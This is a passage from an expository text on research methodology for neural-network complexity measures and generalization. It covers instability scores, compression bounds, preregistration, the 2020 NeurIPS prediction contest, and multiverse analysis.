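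### The instability score

To compare many measures, Zhang and Louis define a score called the conditional measure spread. They take all pairs of runs, r and s, on the same dataset and architecture whose test errors differ by at most δ, and compute

$$\mathrm{CMS}_\delta = \operatorname{median}\,\lvert \log C_r - \log C_s \rvert.$$

Because the score uses logarithms, e^CMS is the typical factor by which the measure differs between two runs with about the same error. To isolate the effect of the hyperparameters, a second version subtracts the spread between runs that differ only in random seed.

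They computed both for three architectures on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with seven learning rates, two optimizers, two stopping rules and eight seeds. For test errors within one point of each other, the typical factors were:

| Measure | Typical factor between runs |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1 |
| Inverse margin | 1.2 |
| Sharpness, noise scaled to each weight | 1.3 |
| PAC-Bayes measure, distance from zero | 1.7 |
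| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Frobenius distance from the initial weights | 4.1 |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | about 10^28 |

The number of weights is perfectly stable because training doesn't change it, and Zhang and Louis say that stability is necessary but not enough. Another weakness of the score is that squaring a measure doubles its CMS and taking the square root halves it, although neither changes any ranking. The enormous value for the product of spectral norms is partly due to this, since a factor of 3 in each of 50 layers multiplies to about 10^24. Taking the 50th root would make the same information look quite stable.

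A fairer version of the test would divide a measure's spread between runs with similar error by its spread between runs with different error. A measure that varies threefold among equally good networks is still useful if it varies a thousandfold between good and bad ones.

### Compression bounds

Some researchers use compression as direct evidence for simplicity. They compress a trained network into a short description, then bound its error using the compressed network's training error and a penalty for the description's length. A bound close to the true error may suggest, but does not prove, that the network generalizes because it is simple.

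Zhang and Louis analyzed compression-based generalization bounds and found that much of their numerical value came from the compressed network's training error. This error was large, and it rose to follow the test error as the amount of data grew. The original networks often have almost no training error. Such a bound may therefore be close to the test error because the compressed network has nearly the same error on the training and test sets, which is better evidence about the compression than about why the original network generalizes.

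They also object that the complexity term stayed almost flat as the training set grew. This is weaker evidence, because if a network learned the same rule from 10,000 images as from 50,000, the length of its description would not need to change. The bound would still tighten, since it divides the complexity term by the number of examples.

### Replies and the function-based bound

Zhang and Louis consider three replies to their argument:

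- *Optimizers affect generalization, so a good measure should respond to them.* They agree that it should respond when the learned function changes. Their complaint is about large swings when predictions and test error stay essentially fixed.
- *Better versions of the measures already correct for scale.* They answer that they tested normalized and margin-based versions too, and still found reversals.
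- *The function-based bound is a poor yardstick*, because it describes infinitely wide networks and ignores much of real training. They say that they use it for calibration only, and that where it fails to follow the error, a measure computed from the trained network may be needed.

The bound concerns a function drawn at random from those that fit all n training examples, with each function weighted by how often a randomly initialized network computes it. For two classes, the error ε of such a function satisfies, with high probability,

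$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon) < \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P} + \ln n + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \ln\frac{1}{\gamma}}{n-1},$$

where P is the probability that a random network labels all the training examples correctly, and δ and γ are the accepted chances of failure. With 10,000 examples, P = e^(−1500) and both chances at 5%, the bound is about 14%. Harder data give a smaller P and so a higher bound.

Zhang and Louis tested the bound by shuffling pixels. When they applied one shuffle to every image, which leaves the task equivalent for a fully connected network, the error stayed at about 3% and the bound at 14.2%. When they shuffled the training and test images independently, the error rose to about 49% and the bound to 53%. The path norm under the independent shuffles ranged from 0.1 to 6.6, depending on the optimizer and stopping rule.

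This is good evidence that the bound tracks how hard the data are. Its stability across optimizers is not evidence of anything, because P depends only on the architecture and the data, so changing the optimizer cannot change the bound. For the same reason, the bound cannot explain why Adam did better than SGD in the MNIST results. Zhang and Louis acknowledge this and argue against judging the bound on that criterion.

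The choice of stress tests therefore deserves the same scrutiny as the choice of measure, particularly since Louis helped develop the bound in earlier work with Valle Pérez. Zhang and Louis list tests that vary the data, the training procedure and the length of training, but none that vary the variance of the random weights, which the bound also depends on. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that one choice of this variance made an earlier version of the bound rank MNIST as harder than Fashion-MNIST. Someone who favoured the path norm might well have tested the variance first.

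### An audit for measures of function complexity

An audit of function complexity would have to separate instability in the estimator from real changes in the function. The researcher can check the estimator on a single trained network, by changing only how she computes the score:

| Measure | Settings to vary while the network stays fixed |
|---|---|
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | Order of the inputs, choice of inputs, compression algorithm |
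| Sensitivity | Size of the perturbation, choice of inputs, search method |
| Fourier measures | Spacing and width of the grid, weighting of the frequencies |

If these changes reorder the networks in a pool, any correlation with generalization depends on the estimator.

Next she would vary the optimizer, learning rate and stopping rule, as Zhang and Louis did. She should compare networks that agree on nearly all their predictions, including those on images outside the test set. Equal test error is too loose a condition, because two networks with 10% error can make their mistakes on entirely different images, and one may really compute a more complex function than the other.

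She also needs changes that *should* move the score. A network that has memorized random labels ought to count as more complex than one trained on correct labels, and she knows this before running the experiment. The shared pixel shuffle is a useful control for fully connected networks, because the shuffled task differs only in the order of its inputs. Lempel-Ziv complexity on the same images, listed in the same order, and sensitivity to single-pixel changes should both stay about the same. The ratio in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* would probably change even though the function is equally simple, because shuffling destroys the difference between coarse structure and fine detail.

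A problem specific to measures that use predicted labels is that they can look stable just because they track error. The imaginary researcher's label file, grouped by true class, would look stable for this reason, since it gives similar scores to networks with similar error. Computing the score on images not used to estimate error helps only if their labels aren't grouped by true class, because networks with similar error on one set of images usually have similar error on another.

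Nobody appears to have published a worst-case test across hyperparameter sweeps for Lempel-Ziv complexity, sensitivity or Fourier measures. Zhang and Louis suggest that measures of the function are probably less fragile than measures of the weights, and call for more work on computing them for large networks. Their main evidence is the function-based bound, which does not give a score for an individual trained network.

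## Fixing the analysis in advance and reporting every analysis

Conditional-independence tests and worst-case tests still leave the researcher with choices, such as how many settings to condition on or which percentile of the sign-error to report. She can keep these choices from inflating her results by fixing the analysis before she sees any results, or by running and reporting every defensible analysis.

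Researchers usually fix an analysis in advance by preregistering it, which means posting a dated public record of their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the results. Medicine adopted preregistration before psychology and economics did. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, counts over half a million entries on ClinicalTrials.gov, a medical trial register launched in 2000, and more than 100,000 on OSF Registries, a general site. In Gelman and Loken's notation, preregistration keeps the analysis choices φ from depending on the data y.

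### What a simplicity-bias study can fix beforehand

The imaginary researcher with the label files made seven choices: measure, estimator, normalization, models, exclusions, statistic and direction. She could have written them all down before training any networks.

A researcher who preregisters only the name of a complexity measure can still choose how to estimate it. She can fix every setting by registering a script that takes a trained network and returns one number, and she can debug the script beforehand on networks from an unrelated project.

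The plan also needs one *primary* measure, whose result decides the question. If a researcher registers eight measures without ranking them, and all eight are useless and independent, there is a 34% chance that at least one will pass a 5% test. The rule for excluding networks must not depend on the generalization gap or the trend, so "drop networks below 99% training accuracy" is acceptable but "drop outliers" is not.

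To predict the direction of the correlation, a researcher has to commit to a view of the target's complexity and the amount of data, since the predicted sign depends on both. She should also say in advance which result would count against the claim. Otherwise she can blame a weak correlation on the measure, which is only a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, and try another.

### A sample plan

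Here is a short plan for testing the claim that, among image classifiers trained with the same settings, those whose predictions are less sensitive to noise make fewer test errors.

| Choice | Plan |
|---|---|
| Primary measure | Sensitivity: the share of images whose predicted label changes when the script adds random noise |
| Estimator | 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images kept out of training; noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1; the same noise for every network |
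| Normalization | None, since rescaling a network's outputs does not change its labels |
| Model pool | Two depths, three learning rates, three batch sizes and ten seeds, which makes 180 networks, each trained on 40,000 images to a loss of 0.01 |
| Exclusions | Networks that miss this loss after 300 passes through the data; the paper gives their number for each setting |
| Statistic | Kendall's tau between sensitivity and test error among the ten networks with the same settings, averaged over the 18 combinations |
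| Direction | Positive: more sensitive networks make more errors |
| Supports the claim | An average tau of 0.10 or more |
| Counts against it | An average tau below 0.10 |
| Everything else | Exploratory, and labelled as such |

The cutoff of 0.10 comes from the variance formula for tau. In a group of ten networks, a useless measure's tau has a standard deviation of 0.25, and averaging over 18 groups reduces this to about 0.06. A useless measure's average would reach 0.10 about one time in 25. If the true average were 0.20, the observed average would fall below 0.10 about equally often. A result below 0.10 is therefore good evidence against a correlation of 0.20 or more, but it doesn't rule out a weaker one.

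Following the plan can't establish whether sensitivity to noise is a good measure of simplicity. A network that makes more errors probably also has more images close to its decision boundary, where noise easily flips a label, so part of any correlation between sensitivity and error could arise that way. Registering the plan commits the researchers to a measure with this weakness.

### Preregistration in machine learning

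Bell and Kampman (2021) note in *Perspectives on machine learning from psychology's reproducibility crisis* that major machine-learning conferences had already hosted several workshops that took only preregistered papers. Herrmann and colleagues consider such efforts encouraging but insufficient first steps. No published study appears to compare the workshop papers with ordinary ones, so it is unclear whether their results held up better.

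Jake Hofman, Duncan Watts and three co-authors adapted preregistration to predictive modelling, where researchers train a model and report how well it predicts. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a post on Gelman's blog by one of the co-authors, Jessica, describes the protocol. It has two phases because researchers often can't choose a type of model before seeing how several types train. Before training, researchers record the problem, the variables, how they will build the dataset, the metrics and the baselines. After training and validation, but before touching the test data, they record the final method and the training details.

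To show why metrics belong in the first phase, she uses the example of predicting how often people will repost a social media post. A model that only predicts whether a post will get at least ten reposts can be nearly 100% accurate, because few posts get that many. A model that predicts the number of reposts from the same data explains about 35% of the variation. Researchers who study complexity measures face a similar choice between Kendall's tau and R².

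Hofman and his co-authors watched six PhD students apply the protocol to predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. They had to remind several students to be specific about metrics and data transformations. Afterwards they asked what the students would have done if the test results had been disappointing. Although the researchers had just explained the purpose of preregistration, three of the six described steps that could invalidate the results unless fully reported, such as retuning the model and reusing the same test data.

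Vaccaro's template is for experiments in which language models act as participants, for instance in economic games. She lists 31 flexible choices in seven groups:

- selecting the agent (such as the model family, the version or the computing budget);
- the tools and memory around it;
- the prompt;
- the design (tasks, stimuli and number of samples);
- processing responses, including what to do with refusals;
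- the analysis (outcome variable, aggregation, statistical test, covariates, number of metrics and exclusions);
- reporting, including pilot studies that the paper doesn't mention.

The analysis and reporting groups apply almost unchanged to complexity measures. Prompts, like estimators, are easy to vary and have no principled default.

The template asks for a history of pilot tests, including how many prompts and models the researcher tried before registering. Trying 15 prompts isn't wrong, but readers need to know about it because the researcher may have kept the one that gave the expected pattern. A complexity study would similarly report how many compressors, perturbation sizes and normalizations she tried on earlier networks. The template also allows staged designs if the researcher states the decision rules beforehand. For example, she could register that she will halve the noise if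 it changes more than half of all labels in a pilot.

### Whether preregistration works

Mathematically, preregistration should work because a 5% test has a 5% false-positive rate if the analysis doesn't depend on the data. We need field evidence to know whether researchers write plans precise enough to constrain their analysis, and then follow them.

Vaccaro cites psychology studies in which preregistered papers report smaller effects and more null results than other papers. We would expect this if preregistration prevents selective analysis. But researchers mostly decided for themselves whether to preregister, and those who did may have been more careful anyway.

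In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, the philosopher Maziarz reviews a wider range of studies and calls the evidence mixed. Published clinical trials reported fewer significant results after 2000, when registration became mandatory, and economists who wrote detailed analysis plans showed fewer signs of tuning their results. But in about half of preregistered psychology experiments, researchers did not report every hypothesis they had registered. A check of 300 psychology papers found that plans often lacked methodological details and that researchers often deviated from them without disclosing it.

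There is even less evidence from machine learning. The study with six students had no comparison group and did not measure whether the protocol made results more accurate. Vaccaro also tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate, under 2,430 specifications. The anchoring index, which is typically 0.3 to 0.6 for people, ranged from below zero to above 1. This is evidence that the choices matter, but it does not test whether the remedy works. Her specifications also include nine models and five questions, so some of the spread probably reflects real differences between models and questions.

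### Objections and replies

Some researchers worry that preregistration would stifle discovery. One of the six students realized that he could not have preregistered his earlier work on the behaviour of transformer models, because it was exploratory. Vaccaro replies that researchers may still explore as long as they label the work exploratory, and that a surprising result is more credible if a preregistered study later confirms it. Research on simplicity bias would lose little under this rule. Valle Pérez and colleagues could still have tried five measures, and a later study would have tested the one they preferred.

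Vaccaro argues that preregistration matters more when experiments are easy to run, because researchers can search through specifications without leaving a trace. Others consider it pointless for such experiments because anyone can rerun them. Shared code doesn't help much, since it reproduces only the analysis that the researcher kept. In complexity research, training a pool of networks takes a lot of compute, but trying another compressor on saved networks takes almost none, so analysis choices are the easiest to search over.

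Neither rerunning an experiment nor preregistering it removes a confound. All five runs of the 2019 sweep of 2,187 networks were confounded by depth. A researcher could preregister a measure that tracks depth and a sweep over three depths, and her prediction would come true because of the confound. The sample plan therefore compares only networks with the same settings.

A dishonest researcher can also run the analysis first and register it afterwards. This is particularly easy with networks that are already public. Vaccaro's template requires researchers to declare that they have not started collecting data, which makes lying riskier but does not prevent it. Jessica concedes that her team's protocol is "still an honor system". A stronger safeguard is to register the plan before anyone trains the networks, or to have someone else hold the networks until the plan is registered.

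Maziarz's main objection would apply even if every researcher were honest and every plan complete. Journals reward novel findings and results depend on small design choices, so each team has a reason to register a design that differs from the published ones. He calls this "pre-hacking". Even without such incentives, if 20 teams each test an effect that does not exist, one of them should get a significant result at the 5% level. A researcher may also know from experience which choice favours her hypothesis, and register that one. For example, a researcher who has read the 2019 sweep knows that rescaling the product of layer norms for depth reverses its overall correlation with the gap, and could register the rescaled version without running anything.

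Vaccaro acknowledges a related limit, that any single registered specification is arbitrary. Registering one analysis stops a researcher from choosing one after seeing the results, but it can't show whether the result would hold under a different, equally reasonable choice. She recommends registering a set of specifications, and Maziarz also recommends running many analyses.

### A contest on hidden networks

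A 2020 contest at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, committed entrants to their complexity measures in a different way. Entrants submitted a measure as code, and the organizers ran it on networks the entrants had never seen. According to Jiang and colleagues, the code received a trained network and its training data and had to return one number, ideally higher for networks with a larger generalization gap. Each task was a pool of networks trained on one dataset with varying settings. The contest's CodaLab page, *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020), lists the dates.

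| Stage | Tasks | What entrants could see |
|---|---|---|
| Public data | 1 and 2 (CIFAR-10 and SVHN) | The networks and their true gaps |
| Development, from 14 July 2020 | 4 and 5 (CINIC-10, another set of small photographs) | Only the score of each submission |
| Final, from 22 October 2020 | 6 to 9 (flowers, pets, clothing and CIFAR-10) | Nothing until the contest had ended |

The score was the conditional mutual information between the complexity measure and the generalization gap, averaged over the tasks. The score doesn't depend on the direction of the relationship, so a measure could rank the networks correctly on one task and backwards on another and still do well. A contest about simplicity would have to score the direction too.

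The winners, Natekar and Sharma, combined two quantities. The first came from the Davies-Bouldin index, which compares how scattered each class is inside the network with how far apart the classes are. In *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020), they say they also tried two other clustering indices and kept this one because it worked best. The second quantity was the network's accuracy on blends of training images. The runner-up, described by Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam in *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric* (2021), measures how much a network's output changes when its input images are altered. Only the runner-up is close to function complexity, because it resembles sensitivity.

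According to *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, the winner's score fell by 41% and the runner-up's by 76%, a sign that current measures don't carry over well to new architectures and datasets. A change in training may have hurt the runner-up's score. The organizers trained the networks in three of the four hidden tasks on altered copies of the images, but list no such alterations for the earlier tasks. Such training makes a network robust to altered images whether or not it generalizes well.

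The winner's 41% is harder to interpret. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* gives the winning measure's score on every task, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Score on each task | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Public tasks | 0.0 and 32.1 | 16.0 |
| Development tasks | 31.8 and 15.9 | 23.9 |
| Hidden tasks | 44.0, 12.6, 9.2 and 25.9 | 22.9 |

The average barely changes between the development and hidden tasks, so the 41% drop probably starts from a higher score that the team reached during development with a different measure or version. If so, much of the drop came from choosing the best of many attempts. The measure's scores in the table ranged from 0 to 44 depending on the task, so a single average probably doesn't describe it well. Other entrants saw similar variation. *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (2020)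 found that what predicted generalization varied from task to task.

### What repeated submissions allow

During the 100-day development stage, each team could submit up to five times a day, so it could see up to 500 scores on two tasks. If the score had been Kendall's tau on one pool of 64 networks, the best of 500 independent useless measures would have a tau of 0.26 on average, although none would be expected to score above zero on new networks.

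OpenAI's *Retro contest results* describes the same problem in a contest for programs that play video games. Teams submitted about 20 times each and could easily tune their programs to the five levels used for the leaderboard. OpenAI therefore tested the latest submission from each of the top ten entrants on 11 new levels.

The 2020 contest hid the final scores until the end, so entrants couldn't tune their measures to them. Its published rules allowed one final submission, but the limit seems to have been looser in practice. After the contest, an entrant complained in the forum post *Final leaderboard does not pick my best submission out of the 3* (Vashisht, 2020) that the leaderboard showed his score of 4 instead of his 6.5. An organizer replied that the official list already had the 6.51. Taking the best of three equally good, independent submissions raises the expected score by about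 0.85 standard deviations. That is small compared with the effect of 500 tries, but it could change the order of close competitors.

After the contest, the organizers released the hidden networks, and researchers began to develop new measures on them. *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) presents a method that beats the top three teams by a large margin on some of the tasks, and suggests that tuning it separately for each task would probably raise the scores further. The paper on perturbation response curves tries many pairings of its own measures, and the best ones beat the winner's average over all eight tasks. It prints whole tables of these pairings, so a reader can see that different ones win on different tasks. But a score on the released networks is weaker evidence than a score from the contest, because researchers could see the results before choosing their measures.

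### Choosing on one pool and confirming on another

A single researcher can get most of the contest's benefit by trying all her specifications on one pool of networks, picking the best, and testing only that one on a second pool.

For specification k, the observed tau on pool A is the true value plus an error that depends on which networks happened to be in the pool:

$$\hat\tau_A(k) = \tau_A(k) + e_A(k).$$

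Choosing the k with the highest observed tau favours specifications with a large positive error, so the chosen specification's error on pool A is positive on average. Its error on pool B is zero on average, because she chose k without looking at pool B. The search therefore does not inflate the estimate from pool B, however many specifications she tried. An ordinary 5% test on that estimate keeps its 5% false positive rate if the test suits the pool's design.

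Testing on new networks from the same sweep rules out only luck, so she also needs a pool with other architectures and data to expose a confound. If the winning specification has a tau of 0.45 on pool A, 0.35 on new networks from the same sweep, and 0.05 on a different architecture trained on different images, then, apart from sampling error, about 0.10 of the original correlation was luck. About 0.30 depended on something specific to the sweep, possibly a confound such as depth.

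A researcher needs about 70 independent networks in the confirmation pool (pool B) to have an 80% chance of detecting a true tau of 0.20. If the test fails and she returns to pool A for her next-best specification, pool B becomes part of the search. After five such attempts with independent, useless measures, the chance that at least one has passed is 23%.

Changing the estimator between pools is harmless if the results don't influence the change. The third-placed team in the 2020 contest made such a change, according to *Ranking Deep Learning Generalization using Label Variation in Latent Geometry Graphs* (2020). Their measure builds graphs from the images, and it was too slow on the hidden tasks, which had more classes. They reduced the number of graphs before seeing any final scores.

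### Running every specification

Steegen, Tuerlinckx, Gelman and Vanpaemel proposed multiverse analysis in 2016 because they saw any single analysis as only one of many that a researcher could defend. In a multiverse analysis, the researcher lists the reasonable options for every choice, runs all combinations and reports all the results. Bell and Kampman recommend doing the same with hyperparameters in deep learning, since a conclusion that holds for only a few combinations is not robust. Herrmann and colleagues cite a comparison of survival-prediction methods in which almost any method, even a simple baseline, could take almost any rank depending on the datasets, metric and way of averaging.

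A specification curve, a method Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson published in 2020, can display such results. It plots the estimates from lowest to highest, and a panel underneath marks which options produced each one.

The 12 versions of sharpness from the 2019 sweep are a small real example of what readers miss when they see only the highest value, although these versions measure weights and not functions. Their Psi values run from −0.54 to 0.52, with a median of 0.30. Ten are positive, but two of the versions have a second published value, and using those values instead leaves eight positive. The panel underneath would show that three of the four lowest versions use the distance from the initial weights, while none of the five highest do.

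Suppose she computes all 144 specifications from the earlier grid (8 measures, 3 estimators, 3 normalizations and 2 statistics) on one pool of 30 networks and counts how many exceed the 5% cutoff.

If there is no real relation, about 7 of the 144 specifications should pass on average. But the specifications are correlated, so they tend to pass or fail together. Under the correlations assumed earlier, there is a 57% chance that none passes, and in the other 43% of cases an average of about 17 pass. Finding 17 passing specifications, or 12% of the grid, would therefore not be unusual without a real relation, even though it is more than twice the expected number.

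Shuffling the generalization gaps within settings, as in the design for testing function complexity, gives a better test. After each shuffle, the researcher counts how many of the 144 correlations pass, then compares these counts with the count from the unshuffled data. This accounts for the overlap between specifications without assuming anything about how they correlate.

### Why the share depends on the grid

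The share of specifications that support the claim can be a misleading summary of a curve, because it depends on which options the researcher put in the grid. Suppose there are eight measures with 18 specifications each, three of the measures are versions of sensitivity, and only their specifications support the claim. The share is then 54 of 144, or 38%. If the researcher now tries ten perturbation sizes for the sensitivity measures in place of three estimators, those measures contribute 180 specifications and the others still contribute 90. The share rises to 67%, even though the networks are the same.

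She could reduce the share just as easily by adding more compressors, or by including options that nobody would defend. Some combinations also make no sense, and including them in the grid changes the share for no good reason. For example, dividing by the margin suits a measure that grows with a network's outputs, but not one that uses only predicted labels.

It is better to count each measure once and report the result by measure. In the example, three of eight measures support the claim, whichever estimators she tries. Even this count depends on which measures she lists, since three versions of sensitivity are hardly three separate measures. It would be more informative to report that the claim holds for sensitivity and fails for compression, so that readers can see what kind of simplicity, if any, goes with generalization.

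A share near 100% can also mislead, because all 144 specifications use the same networks. If depth drives both the measures and the gap, every specification may show the same spurious correlation. Vaccaro warns of a similar illusion, in which a researcher chooses three models from a larger set and then reports that an effect holds across all three. Testing for a confound requires varying the model pool as well. Using three pools and two exclusion rules would increase the number of specifications from 144 to 864.

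The researcher could still choose the grid after seeing the results, so Vaccaro suggests registering the grid along with a rule for combining the results. For a simplicity claim, the rule might be that the average tau within settings must be positive for sensitivity, compression and frequency measures in every pool. A researcher who expects the claim to hold for only one type of measure should name it in the plan, because choosing it from the finished curve would be another search through the results.
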